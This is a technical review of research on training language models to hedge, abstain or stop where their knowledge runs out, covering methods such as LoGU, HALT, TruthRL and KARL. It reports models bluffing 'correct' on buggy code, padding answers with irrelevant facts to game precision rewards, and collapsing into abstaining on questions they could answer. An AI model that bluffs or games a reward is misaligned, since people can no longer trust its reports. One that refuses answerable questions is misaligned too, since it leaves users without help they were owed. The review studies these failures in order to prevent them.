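|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat, born in Paris in 1805. He led the company that built the Suez Canal and died in 1898. | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Doubtful claims dropped | Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat, born in 1805. He led the company that built the Suez Canal. | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubtful claims hedged | Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat, born in 1805, though I'm not sure where. He led the company that built the Suez Canal. I don't know when he died. | 3 | 0 | 2 |
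| Doubtful claims made less specific | Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat, born in France in 1805. He led the company that built the Suez Canal and died in the 1890s. | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All three repairs remove both errors. Dropping the claims leaves no sign that anything is missing, while hedging shows the reader what to look up. The less specific version gives the most information, but details like "the 1890s" are still guesses unless the model can reliably identify the country and the decade.

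As with refusals, one-sided pairs would teach the model a fixed habit, such as writing less, hedging more or being vaguer about everything, including the canal. The dataset also needs pairs in which the repaired version is rejected because the original claim was true. For example, the sentence about the canal company should be preferred to "He was involved in a canal project."

Longer answers create a problem that one-line answers don't, because DPO compares the total log-probability of two whole responses. Training on a pair meant to be about two claims also changes the probability of every other word that differs between the responses.

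### Hedging claim by claim

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, built pairs in which the responses differ in which claims they hedge. The name stands for long-form generation with uncertainty. They used this recipe on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct:

1. The model answers a question, and GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks each one against retrieved passages.
2. For the best version, GPT-4o keeps the true claims and turns false ones into admissions such as "I am not sure when he died."
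3. For the worst version, it keeps the false claims and hedges true ones. The worst biography of de Lesseps would doubt that he was a diplomat and state confidently that he died in 1898.
4. GPT-4o joins each set of claims into fluent text. Ranking best over original over worst gives three pairs per question.

The researchers first ran SFT on the best versions, then DPO on the pairs. The ranking avoids teaching the model to simply prefer hedging or GPT-4o's writing style. GPT-4o wrote the best and worst versions, and both contain added hedges, while the original has neither trait. Both traits are therefore on the preferred side when the best version is paired with the original, on the rejected side when the original is paired with the worst, and on both sides when the best is paired with the worst.

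Under the published formula, the best version of a response keeps all the true claims, hedges at most a quarter as many false ones, and drops the rest, which caps hedges at about 20% of its claims. On biographies, this mostly trains the model to omit false claims rather than hedge them. Mistral's biographies averaged 17.7 true claims and 27.9 false ones, so a typical best version would hedge about four false claims and drop more than twenty.

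The table below gives the results on biographies. Factual accuracy is the share of unhedged claims that are true. A hedge counts as warranted if the model gets that fact wrong when asked about it directly, so the last column resembles abstention precision.

| Model and training | Factual accuracy | False claims per biography | Warranted hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, untrained | 51.9% | 20.4 | – |
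| Prompt asking for uncertainty | 53.8% | 14.9 | 65.4% |
| SFT | 58.5% | 11.5 | 69.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 71.4% | 4.8 | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 38.8% | 27.9 | – |
| Prompt asking for uncertainty | 43.6% | 22.3 | 76.6% |
| SFT | 54.5% | 11.4 | 77.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 65.4% | 6.5 | 80.7% |

DPO raised factual accuracy by 11 to 13 points over SFT but barely changed the share of hedges that were warranted on biographies. That share rose more on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, where Mistral went from 43.5% to 54.6%. The lower share on LongFact than on biographies doesn't mean worse judgement, because only about 14% of the untrained model's claims on LongFact were false, compared with 61% on biographies. Random hedges would therefore have been warranted far less often on LongFact.

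Yang, Zhang and colleagues write that the method preserves the comprehensiveness of the answers. Their claim counts for Mistral suggest a real cost:

| Claims per answer | Correct | Incorrect | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, untrained | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| Biographies, after SFT and DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact, untrained | 28.4 | 4.6 | – |
| LongFact, after SFT and DPO | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

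On biographies, the model lost about five correct claims and 21 incorrect ones, a trade most readers would accept. Six hedges can't account for all 21 errors, so the model must have left most of them out, as the formula would predict. On LongFact, it lost between six and seven correct claims and only two or three incorrect ones. The same caution loses many more correct claims per error removed on subjects the model knows well.

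Leaving out the SFT stage made Llama's hedging worse. After DPO alone, only 62.4% of its hedges were warranted, although its factual accuracy on biographies was 74.8%, higher than with both stages. As with refusals, DPO alone seems to have suppressed errors without teaching the model to replace them with good admissions of uncertainty.

Training on another model's data also reduced accuracy. When the researchers trained Llama on Mistral's claims instead of its own, factual accuracy on biographies after DPO was 69.2% rather than 71.4%, with similar small losses on the other test sets. They conclude that DPO in particular needs the model's own errors, because one model may be certain of facts that another is unsure of. But the largest loss came after SFT, where accuracy on biographies was 46.8% rather than 58.5%, lower than the untrained model's. DPO on Mistral's claims then closed most of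 that gap.

Human readers found the answers most helpful when training aimed for 20% uncertain claims. They rated these answers more helpful than the originals and those from a model prompted to express uncertainty, although the originals were slightly more fluent. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell noticeably. A higher target leaves more false claims in the text as hedges instead of dropping them, and a biography made up mostly of hedges is tiring to read.

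### Stopping where knowledge runs out

Deleting a false claim from an answer doesn't work when later claims depend on it. If the third step of a proof is wrong, for example, the fourth is usually worthless. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) deletes each false claim in a biography, but in mathematics, medicine and code it cuts the response at the first error and adds "Unsure from here." A large Llama model with access to the correct answer finds the errors.

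For each question, the method samples five responses, ranks them by the share of correct parts, and repairs one. It then trains the model on the repaired responses with SFT, using no rejected responses. The level of caution is adjustable, because a weaker response leaves less text after the repair and training on it produces a more cautious model.

The main comparison is with Cheng and colleagues' all-or-nothing approach, which trains a model to answer fully or say "I don't know". Correctness is the share of the given parts that are right, and completeness is the number of right parts divided by the number a full answer needs. The table shows their harmonic mean, the F1 score, for Llama-3-70B. Random trimming cuts the end off each training response at a random point, so that the average length matches HALT's.

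| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| "I don't know" or full answer | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Random trimming | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT beat all-or-nothing training in every column, most clearly on code, where a model can often write several correct lines of a program it can't finish. It beat training on full answers only on biographies, and random trimming did as well as HALT on medical questions. But F1 understates HALT's benefit for anyone who cares more about correctness than completeness, because it weights the two equally.

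Llama-3-70B, tuned for caution and trained on all four subjects at once, reached 87% correctness, compared with 51% after training on full answers. Its completeness averaged 25%, roughly half the level reached with full answers.

A model judge often rated such answers below full ones. Excluding ties, it preferred HALT's biographies to the base model's in 66% of comparisons, but its mathematics in only 45% and its code in 42%. If a builder used this judge to label pairs, partial solutions in mathematics and code would usually lose, and training would teach the model to keep writing past the point where it could answer reliably.

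Marking doubtful parts instead of removing them avoids this loss. A variant of HALT keeps the whole response and labels everything after the first error "Uncertain". Its unlabelled parts were about as reliable as ordinary HALT responses, and its full text was about as complete as a normal answer. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found that removing unfamiliar claims from the training answers made Llama-3.1-8B more truthful but less helpful. Their method likewise keeps the answer, but lists the doubtful claims at the end.

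The lists were hardly informative. The model flagged false claims and left true ones alone with an accuracy of 50% to 55%, averaged over the two kinds, where 50% is chance. Even the best possible cut-off on the researchers' uncertainty measure would have reached only about 62%, so a better layout couldn't make up for how poorly the measure identifies false claims.

### Accuracy on request

A lawyer and someone brainstorming may accept different risks of error from the same model. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore let the user set the share of claims that must be correct. They had Mistral-7B write biographies, asked it how likely each claim was to be true, and removed the least likely claims until the rest met a target. They repeated this for targets from 10% to 100% and ran SFT on the results, with the target in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues similarly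 put confidence levels in front of questions, but here the level controls how much of an answer remains.

The table gives the share of biographies that met the target, for 183 people who did not appear in the training data.

| Target | No target in prompt | Target in prompt, untrained | Target in prompt, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of claims correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
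| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for higher accuracy achieved nothing. Training helped, but even at the strictest setting more than three-quarters of the biographies contained at least one error. The trained column also rises where it should fall. A biography with no errors also meets the 80% target, so a user who wants 80% accuracy would do better to ask for 100%. The model has evidently learned to write much more cautiously when asked for 100%, but the percentages requested don't yet match the accuracy of its biographies.

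### Preferring the more informative truth

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses the opposite fault, answers that are true but say too little. If the question is where de Lesseps was born, "France" is correct but "Versailles" is more informative. Each of the paper's 3,000 training questions has correct answers sorted into levels, with the most informative at level 1. For a question with several answers, such as which awards someone has won, a longer correct list ranks higher.

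Training has two stages. In the SFT stage, the model answers each question. If the answer is correct but could be more informative, the model trains on an answer from the next level up. If it is wrong, the model trains on "I don't know". The second stage, preference training, uses a score of $1/\sqrt{j}$ for a correct answer at level $j$, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

These scores imply how sure a model should be before it gives the more specific answer. Suppose it is certain about France, at level 2, and gives Versailles a probability of $p$. Answering "France" earns $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Answering "Versailles" earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is higher only if $p$ exceeds 85%. But preference pairs record only which answer scores higher, not by how much. "Versailles" beats "France" when it is right and loses when it is wrong, so with equally weighted pairs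 the threshold falls to 50%. DPO on pairs ordered by this score should therefore encourage the model to give specific answers at lower confidence than reinforcement learning on the score itself would.

That difference did not show up in the researchers' one comparison. Llama-3.2-1B scored almost the same for informativeness on GRANOLA QA, a test that grades answers by how specific they are, whether it was trained with PPO (52.4) or DPO (51.9). Its answers were correct more often with DPO.

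With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, DPO raised informativeness on that test from 53.4 to 64.2, compared with 58.0 for SFT on the most informative answers. The model also became more careful on ordinary trivia, with 70.1% of its attempts on TriviaQA correct, up from 53.5%. Skipping the SFT stage lowered that figure to 59.5%, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the untrained model's poor ability to abstain.

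The paper describes this as a gain in both accuracy and informativeness without a trade-off, but the model answered fewer questions correctly. Right answers fell from 53.5% to 47.2% of all questions on TriviaQA, and by about a quarter on Natural Questions, from 28.9% to 21.5%.

The researchers also examined 200 of the trained model's errors. In 84% of them, the original model had been wrong too. In another 13%, the new answer was significantly longer than the old one. The researchers suspect the model learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness, since more informative answers are usually longer in their data.

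### What rewards for precision and detail teach

Builders often choose between long answers by factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, examined what a model learns from such a score. Their reward for a response $y$ has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

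Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that web searches support. The first part measures precision and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful, and adds $\mu$ if a model judge prefers the response to one from a reference model.

Rewarding precision alone discourages adding any claim less certain than those already made. If an answer has 24 claims and 20 are true, the precision term is 20/25, or 0.8. Adding a claim that is true with probability $p$ makes the expected value $(20+p)/26$, which is higher only if $p$ is above 80%. A claim with a 75% chance of being right therefore lowers the expected reward, even if it is what the user most wanted to know. With the detail term at $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold falls to about 71%.

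Neither term depends on whether the claim answers the question, so the safest way to raise both is to add easy facts about something else. In an early run, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a great deal of correct information about immigration law instead of more about him.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and then GRPO, using different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

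| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

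Adding the detail term to precision raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with true but irrelevant general statements. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, with precision about a point and a half lower than in the precision-only run. Making the detail term ten times heavier lowered the win rate again.

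The precision-only run did not produce shorter answers, partly because the "+1" in the denominator gives an answer with a single true claim and nothing else a score of 0.5, while one with twenty true claims scores 0.95. Answers got shorter during the SFT stage, which trained the model on the most precise of ten responses to each question. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

Their DPO experiment is the closest to ordinary preference data. From ten responses per question, they paired the two with the largest gap in precision, if the gap exceeded 10 points and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. After SFT and DPO on 3,700 such pairs, precision was 67.8% and the answers averaged 25.7 supported claims, slightly more than before training. But the win rate was only 37.8%. Matching the lengths kept the model from learning to write less, but the pairs did not train it to stay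 on the subject.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found that responses became shorter under a stricter reward. A response earned 1 if all its claims were correct and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for giving little information. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, ten claims are all correct 60% of the time and two are all correct 90% of the time. Even after the full penalty, the two-claim answer has a higher expected reward than the ten-claim answer, 0.70 compared with 0.60.

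On biographies, Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per answer to 8.0, while the share that was correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. It made slightly more correct claims than before, so the net reduction came entirely from incorrect ones. On LongFact, where nearly 90% of its claims were already right, it lost about six correct claims per answer while removing two false ones, much as Mistral had after LoGU's training.

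Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of this kind but could not fully reproduce any of them. Their version of Chen and colleagues' method raised precision on biographies by only about a point and slightly reduced the number of supported claims. However, they trained it for a tenth of the original steps, so these results are weak evidence about the full method. In 36% of that model's biographies, some claims were true but irrelevant, and excluding irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

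One of the five, FLAME, uses DPO pairs that rank answers to factual questions by precision. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that it improves accuracy but not that it preserves helpfulness. They measured a win rate of 37.7% against a model trained without the factual ranking, while the original paper reported 51.2%. Their figure is close to the win rate for the length-matched pairs, although the comparison models differ.

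### Controlling how much each response covers

If a builder of preference pairs chooses the response with fewer errors, that response often contains fewer claims too. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of pairs built to prevent this. The task was to summarise a patient's hospital stay from the medical records.

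Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight summaries for each set of records. A separate checking model then labelled every claim as supported by the records, contradicted by them or not addressed. Summaries gained points for supported claims and coverage, and lost three points for each contradicted claim and further points for repetition and stock phrases. A pair entered the dataset only if the two summaries' scores differed by at least 2 and their numbers of claims differed by no more than six. The chosen summary could contain at most two claims labelled as contradicted, and the rejected summary had to contain at least one that the checking model had given that label with fairly high confidence.

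Even those surer labels were right only about 29% of the time. The pairs were still useful because the chosen summaries averaged 0.5 flagged claims and the rejected ones 4.8, a gap unlikely to come from labelling errors alone. GPT-4o judged 11.6% of the model's claims to be contradicted before DPO on 1,513 pairs and 6.4% after, while supported claims rose from 12.0 to 14.6 per summary. Two researchers who didn't know which model wrote each summary preferred the trained model's for accuracy in 56 of 100 assessments and the original model's in 18.

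The ablation compared four ways of rebuilding the pairs from the same prompts, with three models trained on each set. GPT-4o's labels are a more independent test than the checking model's, because the checking model helped choose the pairs.

| Pairs | Claims in chosen minus rejected | Contradicted claims | Supported claims | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | +0.1 | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |
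| No coverage or repetition controls | −1.6 | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| No limits on flagged claims | +0.4 | 7.1% | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| Random pairs | −0.1 | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |

Preference pairs built without the coverage and repetition controls had a wider gap in flagged claims between chosen and rejected summaries, so they were better by the checker's labels. But models trained on these pairs made more contradicted claims and fewer supported ones, and repeated themselves about five times as much.

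However, the summaries did not collapse into very short ones as feared, and the number of supported claims stayed slightly above the untrained model's 12.0. The ablation removed several controls at once, so it can't separate the benefit of matching the number of claims from the benefit of penalising repetition. Training on random pairs left repetition almost as high, which suggests that the penalties reduced a fault the model already had.

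The gains were smaller on records from 1,000 other patients. GPT-4o's rate of contradicted claims fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%, and the number of claims per summary barely changed.

Two summaries with the same number of claims can still cover different events. *EAVer* (2026) controls its pairs more tightly in training a model to check claims. Both responses in a pair contain the same searches and evidence and differ only in their verdicts, and the loss counts only the verdict tokens. The 794 pairs correct wrong "supported" and wrong "unsupported" verdicts in nearly equal numbers, so that training doesn't reward the model for rejecting every claim.

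A biography would need more care, because changing one claim can force changes in the sentences around it. But someone building preference pairs could keep the rest of a biography of de Lesseps fixed and vary only his birthplace. They would prefer "Versailles" to "France" if the model reliably knows the town, and "France" to "Paris" if it doesn't.

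## Comparisons made during training

A fixed set of preference pairs reflects the model as it was when the builder sampled its answers, but reinforcement learning can compare responses the model has just written. The PPO runs described earlier also used fresh responses, but a reward model trained on fixed pairs scored them. In the experiments below, a program or a judge model checks each fresh response directly, usually against a stored answer, so the builder needs no pairs.

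### Scoring eight responses at once

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model responds to the same question several times, often eight. Each response then gets a score, called its advantage, which depends on how its reward compares with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It keeps the steps small by capping how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, often at 20%, and by penalizing the model for diverging from the reference model. The updated model then writes new groups of responses.

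Suppose a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model asked repeatedly when the Suez Canal opened gives six wrong dates and abstains twice. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each abstention scores 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. On an easier question, the model gives five right answers and abstains three times. The table also shows the scores under a right-or-wrong reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer.

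| Group | Response | Score, three-level reward | Score, right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrong, two abstaining | Abstention | +1.73 | 0 |
| | Wrong answer | −0.58 | 0 |
| Five right, three abstaining | Right answer | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| | Abstention | −1.29 | −1.29 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, all eight responses in the first group earn −1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. In the second group, that reward discourages abstaining just as the three-level reward does. The right-or-wrong reward therefore discourages abstaining in many groups and encourages it in none.

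The first group serves as twelve preference pairs that rank an abstention above an error, and the second as fifteen that rank a correct answer above an abstention. Nobody had to label either question as known or unknown.

The size of the rewards matters less in GRPO than it appears to. If abstaining earned 0.5 or −0.5 instead of 0, the three-level scores in the table would not change, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between rewards when a group contains only two kinds of response. The exact reward for abstaining matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If abstaining earns 0 and a group has one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the scores are +1.98, −0.90 and +0.54 respectively. Abstaining scores above average here even though the model can produce the right answer, and with a reward of 0 this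 happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

### Paying nothing for an abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages attached, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps. A larger Llama model judged the answers. The table shows averages across the four test sets, with abstentions calculated as the share left after right and wrong answers.

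| Model and reward | With documents: right | With documents: wrong | With documents: abstained | From memory: right | From memory: wrong | From memory: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, three-level | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
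| Qwen, untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-level | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as the worked example suggests. The three-level reward cut errors by more than half in all four cases. Compared with before training, it increased the average number of right answers only for Llama with documents and slightly reduced it in the other three cases, although Wei and colleagues describe the reward as improving accuracy too.

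The trained Llama abstained selectively. When given documents, it abstained on 24.0% of all CRAG questions, or about 55% of those it failed to answer correctly. On a subset so hard that almost no method got any right, it abstained on 84.5%. On GSM8K maths problems, a different subject from the trivia it was trained on, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. A model that learned a refusal sentence by SFT on the same trivia abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

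Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that 0 is best. The figures for right answers below are derived from the published CRAG results.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores an abstention as zero, so it favours the model trained with the same scoring. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the last model would lead 51.6 to 49.2.

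### Collapse into abstention

The same reward can make a model abstain far too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, with no documents and no written reasoning. Abstentions rose quickly early in training, while correct answers fell. In the worst run, which used 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question. All eight responses in a group then earned 0, so no response scored above another and learning stopped.

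Gao and colleagues traced this to the make-up of the groups. Early in training, most groups that affected abstention contained only errors and abstentions, like the first group in the worked example. In every such group, abstaining gets the highest reward as long as it is rewarded more than a wrong answer. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, it also becomes more likely to abstain on questions it could have answered, so right answers appear in fewer groups.

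Their remedy changes both the reward and the schedule. The reward depends on the group:

- If at least one of the eight responses is right, right answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1.
- If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1.

In the earlier group with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the new reward lowers the score for abstaining from +0.54 to −0.38. But it doesn't change the scores in the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, where abstaining still gets +1.73 and a wrong answer −0.58, so the new reward alone can't remove the early incentive to abstain.

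The schedule deals with that pull. For the first half of training, a random half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, under which groups of errors and abstentions give no signal. The other half use the new reward, so the model doesn't forget how to abstain. In the second half of training, every question uses the new reward. These are the results for Llama on Natural Questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
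|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Group-based reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Both stages (KARL) | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Both stages, first stage all right-or-wrong | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The group-based reward alone did about as well as the fixed one, so most of the improvement came from the schedule. Gao and colleagues don't report a run that combines the schedule with the fixed reward, which might have done nearly as well as the schedule with the group-based reward. The last row shows the opposite problem. After a first stage with only right-or-wrong rewards, the model never abstained, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

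Both models gave more right answers with KARL than with the fixed reward on all four test sets, but also more wrong ones. Right answers minus wrong ones was higher with KARL in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL raised right answers by 14 points and wrong answers by 19. Gao and colleagues' own combined score, which penalises heavy abstention more, was higher with KARL there too, at 51.3 against 26.0.

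The group-based reward also uses eight responses to estimate whether the model knows an answer, as refusal pairs did with ten samples and a threshold, and it makes similar errors. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, a group of eight contains no right answer 17% of the time, and a group of four 41% of the time. The reward then doesn't penalise abstaining, even though the model can sometimes answer the question. With groups of four, KARL's right answers fell to 32.2% and its abstentions rose to 56.8%. The reverse error occurs when the model doesn't know the answer but guesses it once, because a single right answer makes the reward penalise abstaining.

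### Raising and lowering the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, added "I don't know" as a fifth option to questions from medical entrance exams and varied the reward for choosing it. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, answering has a higher average reward only when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. The second column gives this threshold.

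| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it attempted and Qwen on about 71%. Granite answered almost no questions once the break-even accuracy rose above its own accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy was above the highest break-even level in the table. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to better internal calibration in Qwen, the larger model, but Qwen's higher accuracy could also explain it.

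A model that knew its chances on each question wouldn't collapse like this. Granite surely had better than a 65% chance on some questions. At a reward of 0, it kept answering the ones it was more likely to get right, and about 71% of its remaining answers were correct. At 0.3, it stopped answering those too. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but this difference is far too large to be chance.

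On open-ended maths problems, by contrast, Granite initially abstained 0.03% of the time, so only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After GRPO with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained. Training it first by SFT, with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", gave GRPO more abstentions to learn from. The model then abstained on 39% of problems, but only 35% of its responses were right, compared with 66% after GRPO alone. The two runs also used different rewards for abstaining, so SFT may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

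### When bluffing pays better than trying

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tried to predict such collapses before training. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python program and says whether it is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker runs the program to confirm this. If it says "correct", it gets the reward without any check, so bluffing "correct" on a buggy program is always rewarded.

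Let the bluff pay $b$ and a confirmed failure pay $r$, and let $p$ be the share of the model's proposed inputs that really do expose a bug. Honest attempts then earn $pr$ on average. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so if $k$ of $n$ responses bluff, the expected advantage of a bluff is

$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

It is positive in every mixed group when $b$ exceeds $pr$. Honesty should therefore survive if $pr/b$ is above 1. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model at several ratios, with these results after 100 updates:

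| Ratio $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model first stopped calling any program buggy, then began to recover. Early training on correct programs pushes the model towards answering "correct" for every program. This push fades as the model learns the right answer for the correct ones. At a ratio of 3, training on buggy programs pushed the model towards answering "buggy" instead, and it called more than half of the correct programs buggy. A large enough reward for admitting a fault makes the model report faults that aren't there, much as one-sided refusal pairs make a model refuse questions it can answer.

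The same formula applies to abstention, where "I don't know" earns a fixed reward that doesn't depend on checking an answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. At the start, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining should have the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

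| Penalty for a wrong answer | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1% to 3% |
| 1.9 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model even abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a penalty of 2.9, slightly past the predicted break-even point, it kept answering because its accuracy rose within 40 updates to above the 75% it needed.

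They call this a race, in which the honest responses have to improve before they become too rare to learn from. To test this, they used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. One reward went only to honest answers that a checker confirmed. The other went to honest answers at random, at the same average rate, so improving did not increase the reward. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty dipped and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68% to 85%, and collapsed in all four runs with random rewards. This is strong evidence that improvement caused the recoveries.

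The collapsed models retained the distinction, though their answers no longer reflected it. A simple classifier of their internal activity, trained before the reinforcement learning, still distinguished between statements that followed and statements that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most results near the threshold are each based on one or two runs.

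The rule also helps reconcile *TruthRL* with *KARL*. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the break-even accuracy is 50%. Before training, Wei and colleagues' models, when given documents, were right on 53% and 56% of the CRAG questions they attempted, while Gao and colleagues' models started at 41% and 34% on Natural Questions. The match is only rough, because Wei and colleagues' models also started below 50% without documents, and they ended up abstaining on 45% and 66% of CRAG questions, which is high but not a collapse. Wei and colleagues' models also reasoned in writing before answering, and both studies divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would lower the threshold on their own logic task from 1 to about 0.77.

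Their suggested schedule resembles KARL's. It starts with a high reward for checked honest attempts, then cuts the reward once the model's success rate has risen enough to keep the ratio above 1. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs using this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, while three runs trained at the lower reward from the start ended 20% to 47% honest.

### Failures that fresh responses remove

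Fresh groups reflect the current model, so training doesn't need labels that describe the model before training. Wei and colleagues tested such labels by marking a question as unknown if none of 256 early samples was right, then giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on those questions. Adding this to the three-level reward lowered right minus wrong from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels going out of date.

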